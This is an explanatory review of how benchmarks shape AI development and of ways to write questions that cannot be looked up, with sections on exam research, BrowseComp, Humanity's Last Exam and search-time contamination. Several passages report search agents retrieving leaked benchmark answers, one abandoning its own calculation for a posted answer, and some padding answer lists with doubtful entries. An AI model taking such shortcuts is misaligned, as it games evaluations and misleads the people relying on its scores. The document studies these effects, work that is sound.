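Washback is the influence of a test on teaching. If markers of a closed-book literature exam reward long quotations, teachers have a reason to make students memorise them. The nearest equivalent in AI is the influence of benchmarks on what developers train models to do.

Researchers widely assume that benchmarks influence developers. According to *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), benchmarks guide which training methods developers adopt and what they count as progress. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) argues that leaderboards encourage developers to raise scores at the expense of transparent methods. Neither statement is a measurement of how much a benchmark changes a developer's plans.

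*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) gives a more concrete example of training on test-like tasks. To keep test questions out of the training data, as a careful teacher would, its researchers compared their 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 problems from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meanings. This check does not show that the benchmarks determined which skills they trained, because command-line work is useful in its own right.

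Training a model for a kind of test is different from training it on the test's questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* calls the first "benchmaxxing", which includes writing similar examples and tuning a model to the answer format, and the second "benchleaking". *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) similarly distinguishes "biased overtraining" on a task from contamination by test samples. Washback corresponds to training for a kind of test, while training on leaked questions is more like studying from a stolen exam paper.

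One sign of benchmaxxing is a score that falls when the tasks change slightly. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested two agents on 89 programming tasks and on versions of them with modified requirements or starting code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's success rate fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the modified ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell further, from 83.8% to 68.0%.

The drops in score are consistent with training aimed at the benchmark, but the modified tasks could also be harder. *LiveBrowseComp* addressed that problem by having people attempt both the old and the new questions, and a similar check would make this result more convincing. Kimi stayed ahead on the modified tasks, so the original benchmark ranked these two models correctly even if it overstated their ability.

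Washback can be useful if the benchmark rewards skills that people need. Developers have a reason to train models to find and check sources if a benchmark allows web search, and to train for recall if it doesn't. Like the students who studied less when they expected an open-book exam, a developer that expects most tests to allow search might put less effort into what the model knows unaided. This too is conjecture, but researchers could look for the effect by comparing successive models from the same developer on tests with and without search. They would also need the developer's account of its training decisions, since its priorities might have changed because of customer demand rather than the tests.

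## Writing questions that cannot be answered by looking them up

When candidates may search the web, an examiner learns little about their understanding from a question that a web page answers outright. Developers of benchmarks for AI agents have the same problem. Examiners and developers have both tried to solve it by changing the questions they ask, and their results show how well each change works against different searchers.

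### Lookup-resistance

A question is lookup-resistant if a searcher cannot answer it just by finding and copying a passage, so lookup-resistance depends on the searcher and the sources available. A candidate with only a ten-year-old textbook cannot look up last year's inflation rate, but anyone with a phone can. If an answer appears only in a Hungarian newspaper, an examiner who reads only English may be unable to find it, while an agent that reads both languages may succeed. Time limits also matter, because the same searcher can find more in a day than in a minute.

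Whether a question can be answered by looking it up is separate from how difficult it is, though the two are easy to confuse. Few people know the fortieth decimal digit of pi from memory, but almost anyone can look it up. Counting the vowels in a sentence the examiner has just written is easy, even though no source gives the answer.

A question about an obscure fact may still be answerable with a single search if it contains the rare words that appear beside the fact on the page. The answer to a new question may also be easy to look up, because the question can ask about a fact that encyclopedias have contained for a century.

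*Assessment of factual recall and higher-order cognitive domains* treats an open-web question as a search task and describes three things a candidate may be unsure of: what information the question calls for, how to search for it, and how to interpret the results. A question about which receptor a drug acts on leaves almost no doubt about what to look for. Examiners can add uncertainty at any of these points, but a question that leaves too much doubt about what information it calls for is badly written, because candidates don't know what the examiner is asking.

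### Recall and application in a medical school exam

Educators often classify questions with Bloom's taxonomy, whose revised version ranks mental processes from remembering through understanding, applying, analysing and evaluating to creating. Web access should help most with questions that test remembering, where the answer is a fact that someone has already written down.

Researchers at Imperial College London tested this prediction when the pandemic forced its medical school to move exams online. In 2019, 320 second-year students took a closed-book exam. In 2020, 337 students took the equivalent exam at home, unsupervised and free to use the internet. Each exam had 128 multiple-choice questions with five options, and students had about a minute for each question. Staff had written the 2020 questions before the pandemic for a closed-book exam, so they had not tried to make the answers hard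 to look up. Two of the researchers sorted the questions by Bloom level and found none above the "apply" level.

| Average score per question | Closed-book, 2019 | Open-web, 2020 | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 73.0% | 88.7% | 15.7 |
| Understanding or application | 70.4% | 84.4% | 14.0 |

The researchers analysed the odds of a correct answer, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. They report an odds ratio of 2.26 for the open-web format and an interaction of 1.28 for recall questions. In a model of this kind, the 2.26 applies only to understanding and application questions, whose odds rose from about 2.4 to 5.4. On recall questions, the format multiplied the odds by 2.26 × 1.28, or about 2.9.

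The result only weakly supports the prediction. The rises differ by 1.7 points, and the two exams shared only 16 questions. The researchers' confidence interval for the interaction, 1.19 to 1.37, is calculated as if every student's answer were a separate trial, and it doesn't account for how much questions of the same type vary. If the questions in each exam are a sample of those the school might have set, the standard error of the 1.7-point difference is about 4 points. The medians fit the prediction better, rising by 18.0 points for recall questions and 9.9 for the others. The overall rise is much too large for the choice of questions to explain.

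The difference may still have causes other than the internet. Different students took each exam, and nobody was watching the second group, so some may have helped each other. The school shuffled the question order to make this harder. Its staff had judged the difficulty of each exam and set the same pass mark for both, which suggests the 2020 questions were not much easier in themselves.

Application questions also became easier, and this is the more useful finding for question writers. The researchers suggest that candidates could find some of the answers online, and that students in a closed-book exam sometimes fail an application question because they have forgotten a fact it depends on, not because they can't apply it. If so, internet access made those questions a better test of applying knowledge by removing a source of construct-irrelevant variance.

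Most students' total exam scores were closer together in 2020, when the middle half spanned 6.2 points, down from 14.9 in 2019. Cronbach's alpha still rose from 0.91 to 0.94. This may be because a few students still scored very low or, as the researchers suggest, because students who searched in similar ways gave similar answers.

The Imperial researchers advise question writers to leave out key terms, so that candidates have to work out their own. A question can describe a patient's symptoms instead of naming the disease, or give a haemoglobin value instead of stating that the patient is anaemic. This agrees with the family medicine study, where the questions that became easier often contained diagnostic keywords. They also recommend that writers run the searches a candidate would try and check the results. The Imperial researchers did not test either piece of advice.

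### What take-home exams suit

Candidates who have days, rather than a minute per question, can look up nearly every fact. In *Take-Home Exams in Higher Education*, Bengtsson (2019) reviews 35 works on such unsupervised exams. He concludes that they suit the higher levels of Bloom's taxonomy and recommends against them for the lowest, where students can take answers from the internet or from each other.

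One of the reviewed works suggests that an in-class politics exam might ask for the three branches of the US federal government, while a take-home exam might ask whether we should have governments at all. Another suggests giving students a graph and asking them to draw conclusions about values between or beyond the plotted points. Others recommend requiring answers to refer directly to course material, which an outsider paid to write them would not have.

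These writers have little evidence for the view they share. Bengtsson found no study that directly tested which levels of the taxonomy the format suits, and 15 of the 35 works, some of them personal reflections or case studies, did not meet his standard for validation. The sociologists Spiegel and Nivette read his review as finding that take-home and in-class exams serve different purposes and that neither has a clear advantage.

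A question's level in the taxonomy also only partly predicts whether its answer can be looked up. Asking whether we should have governments calls for evaluation, but political philosophers have published many answers, and a student could adapt one. Counting the overdue invoices in a client's private spreadsheet takes very little thought, but a search won't find the answer. Higher-level questions are still less likely to have a single passage that a student can copy for full marks, provided the marker rewards the argument and not just a sensible conclusion.

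### Changing the wording

Examiners who want to keep a question at the same level can try rewording it. Many use test banks, collections of questions that publishers supply with textbooks and that students can often find online with the answers. Golden and Kohlbeck (2020), in *Addressing cheating when using test bank questions in online Classes*, compared test-bank questions with paraphrases of them in three online auditing courses. According to a summary by the University of Guelph, they first tested whether both versions of each question measured the same concept at the same difficulty, then randomly chose one version for each topic on the exam.

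Students correctly answered 80.4% of the verbatim questions and 69.1% of the paraphrases. Golden and Kohlbeck attribute the 11.3-point gap to searching, since a student who searches for a paraphrased question won't find a page that matches it. The gap persisted after they accounted for an honour code and proctoring software.

*Study*, an issue of The Cheat Sheet, a newsletter about academic cheating, reports on an accounting quiz by Emerson and Smith of Salisbury University. The first ten questions came straight from a test bank. The next ten required the same calculations and changed only surface details such as names, so that "Amy's flower shop" might become "Universal Studios". Emerson and Smith then gave the quiz with a lockdown browser, which blocks other websites on the same device.

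| Average score out of 10 | Original questions | Altered questions |
|---|---|---|
| Web available | 8.01 | 5.63 |
| Other websites blocked | 6.65 | 5.63 |

Blocking the web lowered scores on the original questions but not on the altered ones, which is good evidence that students had looked up the originals and that changing the details was enough to stop them. But blocking only reduced the gap between the two sets from 2.38 points to 1.02, so web searches on the same device explain only about 57% of it. Some students may have used their phones, which the lockdown browser did not monitor. The altered questions also came last every time, when students may have been tired or short of time.

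Weak understanding can produce a similar gap among honest students. In *Superficial Code-guise*, Fowler and Zilles (2021) changed the surface features of homework questions in an introductory Python course and used the new versions in assessments. Students had seen the original questions, but they did not consistently do better on the altered versions than on entirely new questions. Some had apparently learned to answer a particular question without learning the method behind it. A lower score on an altered question is therefore weak evidence that a student cheated, but the altered question is probably the better measure of what the student can do.

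Changing a question's details also stops only some searchers. Emerson and Smith sent an altered question to Course Hero, a website that sells homework help, and an expert there answered it in under half an hour. The expert could do the accounting and so didn't need to find a matching page.

### GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam

GPQA, a 2023 benchmark of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, tested whether people could answer its questions by looking them up. Specialists in each field took the questions, as did skilled people from other fields, who could use the web. Specialists scored about 65% and the others 34%, according to the leaderboard site CodeSOTA. Each question has four options, so the non-specialists did only moderately better than the 25% expected from guessing.

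This design is strong because it specifies who is searching and measures how well they do. The result applies to people who lack training in the field and have limited time to acquire it. Models now do far better. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of that model, lists a score of 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset. Unlike the people GPQA's developers set out to stop, a model that has learned as much science as a specialist may not need to search at all, so its high score does not mean the answers have become easy to look up.

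For *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected questions from nearly 1,000 experts. They required each question to be "non-searchable" and to have one short answer that a program could check. Contributors could combine published information in a new way or draw on unpublished research. A $500,000 prize fund encouraged them to put in effort.

The selection had several stages:

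1. Contributors tried each question on several leading models. If the models answered it correctly, it was out.
2. About 13,000 questions survived more than 70,000 such attempts.
3. Reviewers with graduate degrees suggested improvements.
4. The organisers and expert reviewers made the final choice, and 2,500 questions are now public.

The first-stage check measured how hard a question was for those models, not how hard it was to look up. A multiple-choice question passed if the models on average did worse than guessing. One published example asks how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. The question is obscure, but the exact anatomical terms it uses for the bone's position and the muscle beside it include the keywords that the Imperial researchers would leave out. Whether the answer can be looked up depends on whether any accessible source describes the tendons.

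The first models that Phan and colleagues tested scored between 2.7% (GPT-4o) and 13.4% (o3-mini, on the questions without images). They point out that the scores were low partly by design, because they had removed questions that models could answer. They thought it plausible that models would exceed 50% by the end of 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI listed 65.0% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 57.2% for GPT-6 Astra, both with tools. Two months later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) placed Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second on the HLE-Diamond benchmark.

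Scores with and without tools are better evidence of how well questions resist lookup than the totals are. The table uses figures that R&D World (2026) collected from the developers. The last column is the gain from tools divided by the percentage of questions the model missed without them.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain as a share of questions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% | 13% |
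| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 16% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 18% |

Tools reduced the shortfall by less than a fifth for all four models. Search reduced the shortfall on BrowseComp by 62% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, although that was a different model under different settings. *Humanity's Last Exam* is therefore still fairly resistant to lookup. Most of the rise from 13.4% came from models knowing more or reasoning better, since Mythos 5 scores 59.0% without tools. Experts may also disagree on some of the remaining questions, and search could not reliably recover those marks.

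### BrowseComp

BrowseComp's developers took the opposite approach. They wanted agents to search, so they wrote questions whose answers are on the web but hard to find. *WebResearcher* (2025) describes BrowseComp as a test of persistent browsing in which an agent has to connect several hard-to-find facts. BrowseComp-ZH, the Chinese version, contains 289 questions in 11 subject areas. According to *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents* (2026), its developers started with the answer, which had to be short, objective and easy to verify, and then wrote the question.

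Working backwards makes the answer much easier to check than to find. Suppose the answer is the title of a forgotten novel. The question writer looks up facts about the novel and chooses a few that are unremarkable on their own: it came out in the 1930s, its author had trained as a vet, and the author's sister kept a lighthouse. Someone who has the title can confirm all this in two minutes, but someone with only the clues might have to check 5,000 novels from that decade, which would take about 167 hours at two minutes each.

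Looking for vets who wrote novels would be faster, so the question also tests whether the searcher chooses a good route. But a question like this is hard to look up mainly because searching takes time, and agents have more time than people do. The people who attempted BrowseComp for the *LiveBrowseComp* comparison solved 30% of it, while OpenAI reports a score of 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Adding agents also raises the score. R&D World lists 88.0% for a single Claude Mythos 5 agent and 93.3% for several working together.

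Part of these scores may come from memory or from leaked copies of the questions. Even so, BrowseComp has probably lost most of its difficulty for the best agents while remaining hard for people. This leaves little room to measure further improvement, though it is not a flaw in a test of searching. *DeepWeb-Bench* (2026) cites reports that current products have largely saturated earlier browsing benchmarks, scoring close to the maximum.

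| Benchmark | What makes lookup hard | Earlier result | 2026 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Searchers lack the training to use what they find | 34% (non-specialists with the web) | 96.0% on GPQA Diamond (GPT-6 Astra) |
| *Humanity's Last Exam* | Few sources state the answer, and many questions need expert reasoning | 2.7% to 13.4% (first models tested) | 65.0% (Claude Fable 5.1, with tools) |
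| BrowseComp | The clues fit many pages, and checking them takes hours | 30% (people with at least two hours) | 91.5% (GPT-6 Astra) |

### One question in four versions

An invented example about the herd immunity threshold shows how much each kind of rewriting achieves. The threshold is the share of a population that must be immune before an infection stops spreading to more and more people. In the simplest model, it is 1 − 1/R, where R is the number of further cases each case would cause in a population without immunity.

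1. Recall: What is the formula for the herd immunity threshold?
2. Paraphrase: Each person with an infection would pass it to R others if nobody were immune. What share of people must be immune before the number of new cases stops growing?
3. Application to a new case: A town has 40,000 residents, and a fifth of them are already immune to an infection, though nobody knows which ones. Without immunity, each case would cause four more. A vaccine protects 90% of the people without immunity who receive it. How many residents, chosen at random, must the town vaccinate to stop new cases from growing?
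4. Analysis of private data: Here are the town's unpublished case reports, blood-test results and vaccination records. Has the town reached the threshold, and what missing information would be most likely to change your answer?

| Version | Keyword searcher | Capable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Copies the formula from the first result | Answers from memory |
| Paraphrase | Pastes in the question and may find no match | Recognises the concept and answers as before |
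| New case | Finds a standard formula and may get 33,333 | Adapts the formula and gets 30,556 |
| Private data | Finds methods but no answer | Can analyse the records, but has to judge how far to trust them |

In the new case, copying a widely published formula gives the wrong answer. With R at 4, the threshold is 75%. The formula divides the threshold by the vaccine's effectiveness, 0.75/0.9, to get 83.3% of the town, or 33,333 people. But it assumes that nobody is immune at the start, and here 20% of residents already are. If the town vaccinates a share v of its residents, the share still without immunity is 0.8 × (1 − 0.9v). This has to fall to 25%, so v is 76.4%, or 30,556 people.

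A student who understands where the formula comes from can work this out, and so can a capable agent, with or without a search engine. Neither can easily copy the answer, but the question is difficult only for the student. For an evaluator who wants to measure reasoning, the agent's success is a valid result unless the agent found a page with the worked solution.

The private data are a stronger safeguard against lookup because the answer can't be found anywhere else. The test taker has to estimate R from incomplete reports, decide whether the people who had blood tests represent the town, and notice if the same resident appears twice. A search can turn up methods for all of this, but it can't reveal which problems these records have.

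This version takes more work to write and mark, since the examiner needs data, a reference analysis and a rubric that allows for more than one defensible answer. It also tests a different construct, so a student who knows the formula perfectly could still fail. If the examiner wants to know whether students remember the formula, the exam has to be closed-book.

Agents still fail many tasks that depend on unpublished records. *DAYJOB*, a benchmark from Surge AI, a company that works with AI developers, gives agents 50 professional tax assignments with a total of 1,789 files. The agents have to examine clients' records and spot issues the clients may have missed. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8% of its attempts. GPT-6 Astra scored 40.9% on OpenAI's internal set of data science tasks.

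These low scores reflect the length of the tax assignments and the strict grading, as well as the difficulty of questions that can't be answered by looking them up. An attempt passes only if it meets 95% of the rubric, so an agent could do most of the work well and still fail. Still, the scores suggest that agents find it harder to work through unfamiliar records than to find a fact on the web.

### Which designs last against agents

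The paraphrase result applies only to searchers that match text, because it depended on students pasting in a question and looking for the same words. An agent can search by meaning, and in *BrowseComp-Plus* every model did better with the retriever that compared meanings than with the one that matched words. The agent can also write its own query or solve the problem directly, like the expert at Course Hero, so changing "Amy's flower shop" to "Universal Studios" does not stop it.

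Leaving keywords out of questions should remain effective only a little longer. It works on hurried students because they have to infer the diagnosis before they can search for it. An agent with a specialist's knowledge can often infer the diagnosis at once and then search for the disease by name. Leaving keywords out may still help against weaker models, and evaluators could test this by giving the same agents each question with and without the keywords.

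Questions that require judgement after retrieval are more likely to resist lookup. This part of the finding applies to agents as well as people, because in both cases no passage contains the finished answer. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle in 900 tasks across 17 fields. Many questions in earlier benchmarks have a single answer, but these tasks may require an agent to assemble a complete list from scattered pages, recognise when two names refer to the same thing and decide when to stop looking.

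Some agents stopped too early, while others padded their lists with doubtful answers to improve the chance of including the right ones. A better search engine might reduce the first error by finding more candidates, but the agent would still have to decide which ones to leave out.

The tasks in *DeepWeb-Bench* also require calculation. An agent has to reconcile figures from many sources, combine them into an answer that no source gives, and state its assumptions. These answers are hard to score because two careful analysts could choose different assumptions and reach different figures. The evaluator has to either specify the assumptions, which makes the task easier, or accept a range of answers.

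Judgement questions will not stay difficult indefinitely either. Models improved greatly on *Humanity's Last Exam* without tools, and they may do the same here. The benchmark still measures what its developers intended if scores rise because agents judge evidence better, but not if scores rise because someone has posted the answers.

Recent material protects a question most completely, but for the shortest time. *LiveBrowseComp* relies on recent facts because a model cannot remember an event that happened after its training ended. Searching cannot help either until someone publishes the answer. After that, the question tests searching, and it may test recall once developers train a model on the published material.

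ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that models might already have been exposed to the older flaws in the test, so it checked its results with a new version built from flaws from the previous three months.

| Model | ExploitBench | Version with flaws from June to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% |

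Both models did much worse on the recent flaws, possibly because they had already seen the older ones, though the newer flaws may also be harder to exploit. The relative gap between the models was also larger on the new version, where Astra scored about seven times as high as Sol.

One of the works in Bengtsson's review lists as a disadvantage of take-home exams that each question can be used only once. Benchmarks have the same problem on a larger scale, because a student who gets an old question can share it with some friends, while a developer that trains on it passes the answer to every copy of the model. Phan and colleagues therefore kept some questions private to check whether models did suspiciously well on the public ones.

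Whether a question can be answered by lookup depends on the searcher and the sources, so evaluators have to check it with the agents they plan to test. They can compare repeated runs with and without tools, then read the transcripts for questions the agent answered correctly only with tools. If the agent copied its answer from one page, the question does not resist lookup by that agent. If it combined several pages or corrected a misleading one, the question required more than lookup. Evaluators should record the date of the check, because the agent may soon improve or the answer may appear online.

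## Questions whose answers are already online

A question that nobody can look up may become easy once a test taker posts it online and someone replies with the answer. Testing specialists call this item exposure. The problem is older than the web. Lancaster and Cotarlan (2021), in *Contract cheating by STEM students through a file sharing website*, compare answer-sharing sites to the archives of past solutions that student fraternities kept for their members. The problem is worse for AI benchmarks, because their developers often publish the questions and answers themselves.

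### Item exposure in education

Lancaster and Cotarlan counted the "homework help" requests in five science and engineering subjects on Chegg, an answer-sharing site. Anyone could read the questions, and subscribers could post up to 20 a month and read every answer. Between April and August 2019, users posted an average of 6,759 questions a day. In the same months of 2020, after many universities had moved teaching and exams online, the average rose 196% to 20,025. From September to March, the increase over the previous year had been only 13%.

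The count includes ordinary homework, so it does not show that exam cheating tripled. But many posts listed the marks available or contained numbers that exam software seemed to have randomised, and some users posted long runs of short questions. Questions appeared immediately, so a student could get an answer before the exam ended. Of the questions posted on 1 March 2020, 86% received at least one answer. However, Lancaster and Cotarlan cite a review of one such site where 56% of the solutions were worse than those in instructors' manuals.

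Instructors can write new questions for every exam. This stops students from finding old answers, but not from requesting new ones during the exam. Another proposal is to give each student different data. A student can still post the question, but the instructor can use the data to identify who posted it.

Large testing organisations usually draw each exam from a much larger pool of questions. Suppose an organisation draws 60 questions for each candidate from a pool of 1,200. The average exposure rate, the share of candidates who see a given question, is 60/1,200, or 5%. If a website has the answers to 120 of the questions in the pool, a candidate who memorised them all would see six of them in the exam on average. If every candidate had the same 60 questions, one leak could expose the whole exam.

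Adaptive tests, in which software picks each question based on the candidate's previous answers, also need a limit on how often any one item appears. Without it, the software would keep choosing the most discriminating items, and these would leak soonest. Examiners can also use the displacement figures from recalibration to find items that become easier from one year to the next, and retire them. These measures are expensive because the organisation has to write and calibrate many items that most candidates never see.

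### Leaks into training and leaks during search

A benchmark's answers can reach an agent in two ways. If they were in the model's training data, the model may have memorized them, and taking away its tools will not remove them. In search-time contamination, the agent retrieves material derived from the test while taking it, such as a copy of the questions and answers. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, points out that search-time contamination can inflate scores even on a benchmark that was clean when built.

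Each kind of leak needs its own check. Researchers can look for training leaks by writing new questions that closely match the old ones. The survey cites a remake of a school mathematics benchmark on which accuracy fell by up to 8%. Researchers can look for search-time leaks by reading the transcripts. Restricting what an agent retrieves does not address training leaks, as *Reconstruction* (2026) acknowledges about its own test, in which models must recover a paper's central idea from earlier literature.

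As with the *LiveBrowseComp* results, a high score without tools does not prove that the answers leaked into the training data. Pang, Su and colleagues (2026) report in *Glasseek* that GPT-5.5 answered up to 28% of BrowseComp's questions with no web access, while a group of smaller open models averaged 1.5%. They attribute the difference to broader knowledge, but leaked answers could also explain it.

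### Copies on Hugging Face

In *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), Han, Mankikar and colleagues measured search-time leaks in three Perplexity agents. They ran the agents on *Humanity's Last Exam*, GPQA and SimpleQA (a set of 4,326 short factual questions) and logged the address of every page the agents retrieved. Users had uploaded copies of the benchmarks, with answers, to Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share datasets. The researchers counted a question as leaked if any retrieved address contained both "huggingface" and the benchmark's name.

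By this measure, about 3.4% of the questions in *Humanity's Last Exam* leaked to each agent. The rate was 1.0% to 1.2% for SimpleQA and 1.9% to 4.2% for GPQA. In some transcripts, the agent wrote that it had found the dataset, and in one it abandoned its own calculation for the posted answer.

The detector misses copies on other sites or under other names. It also doesn't check whether a page contains the question or the answer, so it can flag pages that contain neither. For *Humanity's Last Exam*, it looked for the letters "hle", which would also match a dataset about athletes because the word "athletes" contains those letters.

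On *Humanity's Last Exam*, the agents did better on leaked questions than on the others, by about 20 points for Sonar Deep Research. The leaked questions might have been easier, so Han and colleagues reran them with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15 points. This drop is much better evidence than the original gap that the copies helped, although blocking the site also removed any legitimate pages there.

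The effect on the total score is small:

effect on total = share of questions leaked × fall in accuracy on them = 0.034 × 15 ≈ 0.5 points

The 15-point difference is also uncertain because it comes from only about 80 questions per agent. If three in ten answers changed between the two runs, the 95% interval for one agent would be roughly 4 to 26 points, and the effect on the total would be between 0.1 and 0.9 points.

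Han and colleagues warn that a 3% leak could decide which model leads on *Humanity's Last Exam*, where OpenAI's o3 was only 2.2 points ahead of its o4-mini. A half-point difference could not reverse that order, but it could matter in a closer contest, especially if only one agent has access to the copies. Han and colleagues tried agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page.

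Leaks can be much larger on other benchmarks. Pang and colleagues checked five agents on BrowseComp, counting a leak only if the agent had sought benchmark material and a second model confirmed that the retrieved text matched the question. Leak rates ranged from 2.1% to 11.2%, and blocking the sources lowered total scores by 0.1 to 5.1 points. Agents-A1 lost the most. Its accuracy on leaked questions dropped from 91.6% to 46.5%, which matches the formula's result (0.112 × 45.1 ≈ 5.1).

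These agents found answers in copies of the dataset, in the appendices of research papers and in other researchers' published logs of earlier agents' attempts. Finding an answer did not always change the result. In one transcript, the agent worked out the answer from independent sources before it came across the leaked one.

### Searching under different conditions

Han and colleagues also ran the full benchmarks under several search conditions.

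| What the agents could search | Scores on *Humanity's Last Exam* and SimpleQA |
|---|---|
| The whole web | Highest |
| The web without Hugging Face | Slightly lower |
| Only pages dated before the benchmark's release | Lower, but well above no search |
| Nothing | Much lower (about a third of the full-web score for Sonar Deep Research on *Humanity's Last Exam*) |

Most of the benefit of search therefore did not depend on Hugging Face. The date limit removes copies on every site if the dates are right, but it also removes new research that an agent could legitimately use. The difference between the first and third rows is therefore not a clean measure of leakage.

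The dates are often wrong or missing. Perplexity's filter relies on each page's metadata, so pages without it may get through. *BioStudyBench* (2026), which tests agents on recent biomedical studies, found that some databases give 1 January when they lack the exact date. Its software therefore checks each date again after the search. None of the 8,071 records its tools returned had a date after the limit.

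GPQA scores barely changed under any condition, even with no search. The agents could answer most of the questions from the models' existing knowledge, so leaked answers could add little. But when Han and colleagues looked only at the leaked GPQA questions, blocking Hugging Face lowered Sonar Deep Research's accuracy. Leaked questions made up only 4% of the set, so even a 15-point fall on them would lower the overall score by just 0.6 points.

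### Leaks in medical benchmarks

Repository addresses reveal nothing about answers on forums, flashcard sites or exam-preparation pages. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked for these too, and distinguished three types of leak:

- In benchmark metadata leakage, the search results include links to benchmark material, such as a page with the dataset's name in its address.
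- In question-context leakage, the agent retrieves the question's wording or source passage, but not the answer.
- In explicit answer leakage, the agent retrieves the question together with its correct answer.

They detected the first type by matching web addresses, the second by measuring the longest run of text a page shared with the question, and the third by asking a language model to judge the page. They mainly checked Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent whose transcripts they could read in full. The table gives its results on six sets of medical or scientific questions. The leak shares are calculated from their question counts.

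| Benchmark | Questions | Explicit answer retrieved | Score without search | Score with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 24.3% | 72.5% | 87.3% |
| MMLU (medical) | 544 | 7.7% | 92.0% | 94.9% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 3.0% | 73.2% | 76.2% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 2.7% | 89.0% | 91.3% |
| *Humanity's Last Exam* (biology and chemistry) | 149 | 2.0% | 15.4% | 24.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 0.9% | 28.5% | 40.6% |

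MedMCQA comes from Indian medical entrance exams, and exam-preparation sites have been copying its questions for years. On MedXpertQA, by contrast, search raised the score by 12 points although the agent retrieved explicit answers to fewer than 1% of the questions, so nearly all of that gain must have come from something else.

The judge model was fairly accurate. People confirmed 95% of the answer leaks it flagged on MedQA and all of those it flagged on Medbullets. It also found 83% of the leaks that people had identified in 160 Medbullets questions, but this figure is imprecise because it rests on a handful of leaks. Nobody measured how many leaks the judge missed on the other benchmarks.

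Wang and colleagues report that leaks inflated scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on the questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*. The 4% figure appears to be the difference between the agent's score of 24.8% on all 149 questions and its score of 20.8% on those with no suspicious link. But the agent retrieved explicit answers to only three of the 149 questions, which could have added at most 2 points. The rest of the gap would have to come from weaker leaks, and Wang and colleagues found that these did not consistently help.

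The comparison assumes that leaked and unleaked questions are equally difficult, which is doubtful. On MedQA, the agent scored 88.0% when a suspicious link appeared and 92.8% when none did. Seeing a link is unlikely to have lowered its score. More likely, harder questions take more searches, so such a link has more chances to appear.

The estimated effect of leaks depends heavily on how well the agent is assumed to do without them. On MedMCQA, the agent got 94.9% of the questions with explicit leaks right. If it would otherwise have scored 84.7% on them, as it did on the rest, the leaks added about 2.5 points to its total. If it would have scored 61.7%, as it did on questions for which it found only the wording or source, the leaks added about 8 points.

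Comparing an agent's tentative answers before and after a leak avoids this problem, because the question stays the same. On MedQA, 7.7% of these answers were correct just before the agent retrieved an explicit answer, and 89.7% were correct just after. When only a suspicious link appeared, accuracy fell from 48.4% to 30.9%, so the rise after an explicit answer is not just due to agents improving as they search. But the starting figures are too low, because Wang and colleagues counted agents that had not yet offered an answer as wrong.

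*Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (Luo and Peng, 2026) avoids these difficulties with a controlled experiment. Three small models answered the same 135 questions under three conditions: with only the permitted documents, with the correct answer added to one document, and with a wrong answer added in the same place with the same wording. The models scored 19.1 to 25.9 points higher with the correct answer than with the wrong one. Since the documents were otherwise identical, the models must have used the planted answers.

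Leaked answers can hide differences between models. In a test with planted answers, the larger of two Qwen models led the smaller by 5.0 points with the permitted documents, but the lead disappeared when both could read the correct answers. Because the answers were planted, the test doesn't measure how common leaks are on the real web.

Finding leaked answers often doesn't necessarily raise a model's score much. Wang and colleagues found that Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 97% without search and 99% with it, so search improved its score by only 2 percentage points.

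### Finding the article behind a question

Many questions come from published articles. Suppose an examiner turns a case report about a patient with a rare disease into a diagnosis question. An agent searches for the symptoms, finds the report and copies the diagnosis. It has read the examiner's source without seeing the test or its answer key.

Researchers differ on how to classify retrieval of the article a question was based on. Wang and colleagues include it under question-context leakage. Han and colleagues count only material derived from the test, which would exclude an article published before the test. *CLEAR* (2026), a study of medical question answering, counts retrieval of the source article and of the test item separately. It found no test items in the retrieved documents, but warns that systems may still find the original articles.

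Whether the agent's search counts as research or leakage depends on what the test is meant to measure. If the test measures how well agents find published evidence, the agent did what it should. If it measures diagnosis, the agent's success is poor evidence of how it will perform in practice, because the next patient will not have a case report online. Evaluators can therefore ask whether a document like the one the agent found will exist when people use the agent.

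Whether finding a source online counts as leakage depends on what the test is meant to measure. PubMedQA consists of yes-or-no questions about biomedical studies, and models are usually given the abstract of the relevant study. Wang and colleagues tested Valyu, an agent that searches curated sources such as the PubMed database, and found leaks on 65 of 100 PubMedQA questions (elsewhere in the paper they say 78%) but none on MedQA. If the agent found the abstract, it had only what models are usually given. That would be leakage in a test of unaided knowledge, but not in a test of reading abstracts.

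The source is easier to rule out when the task is to produce something new. *SurveyLens* (2026) asks agents to write surveys of research topics and scores the results against surveys by experts. Of 197 surveys by deep research agents, 93 drew heavily on the expert survey used to score them. When a user asks for a survey of a new topic, there is no such text for the agent to borrow from. *TaxoBench* (2026), which has a similar task, replaced each source survey's title with a neutral description of the topic when testing newer agents, because the exact title could lead them straight to the survey.

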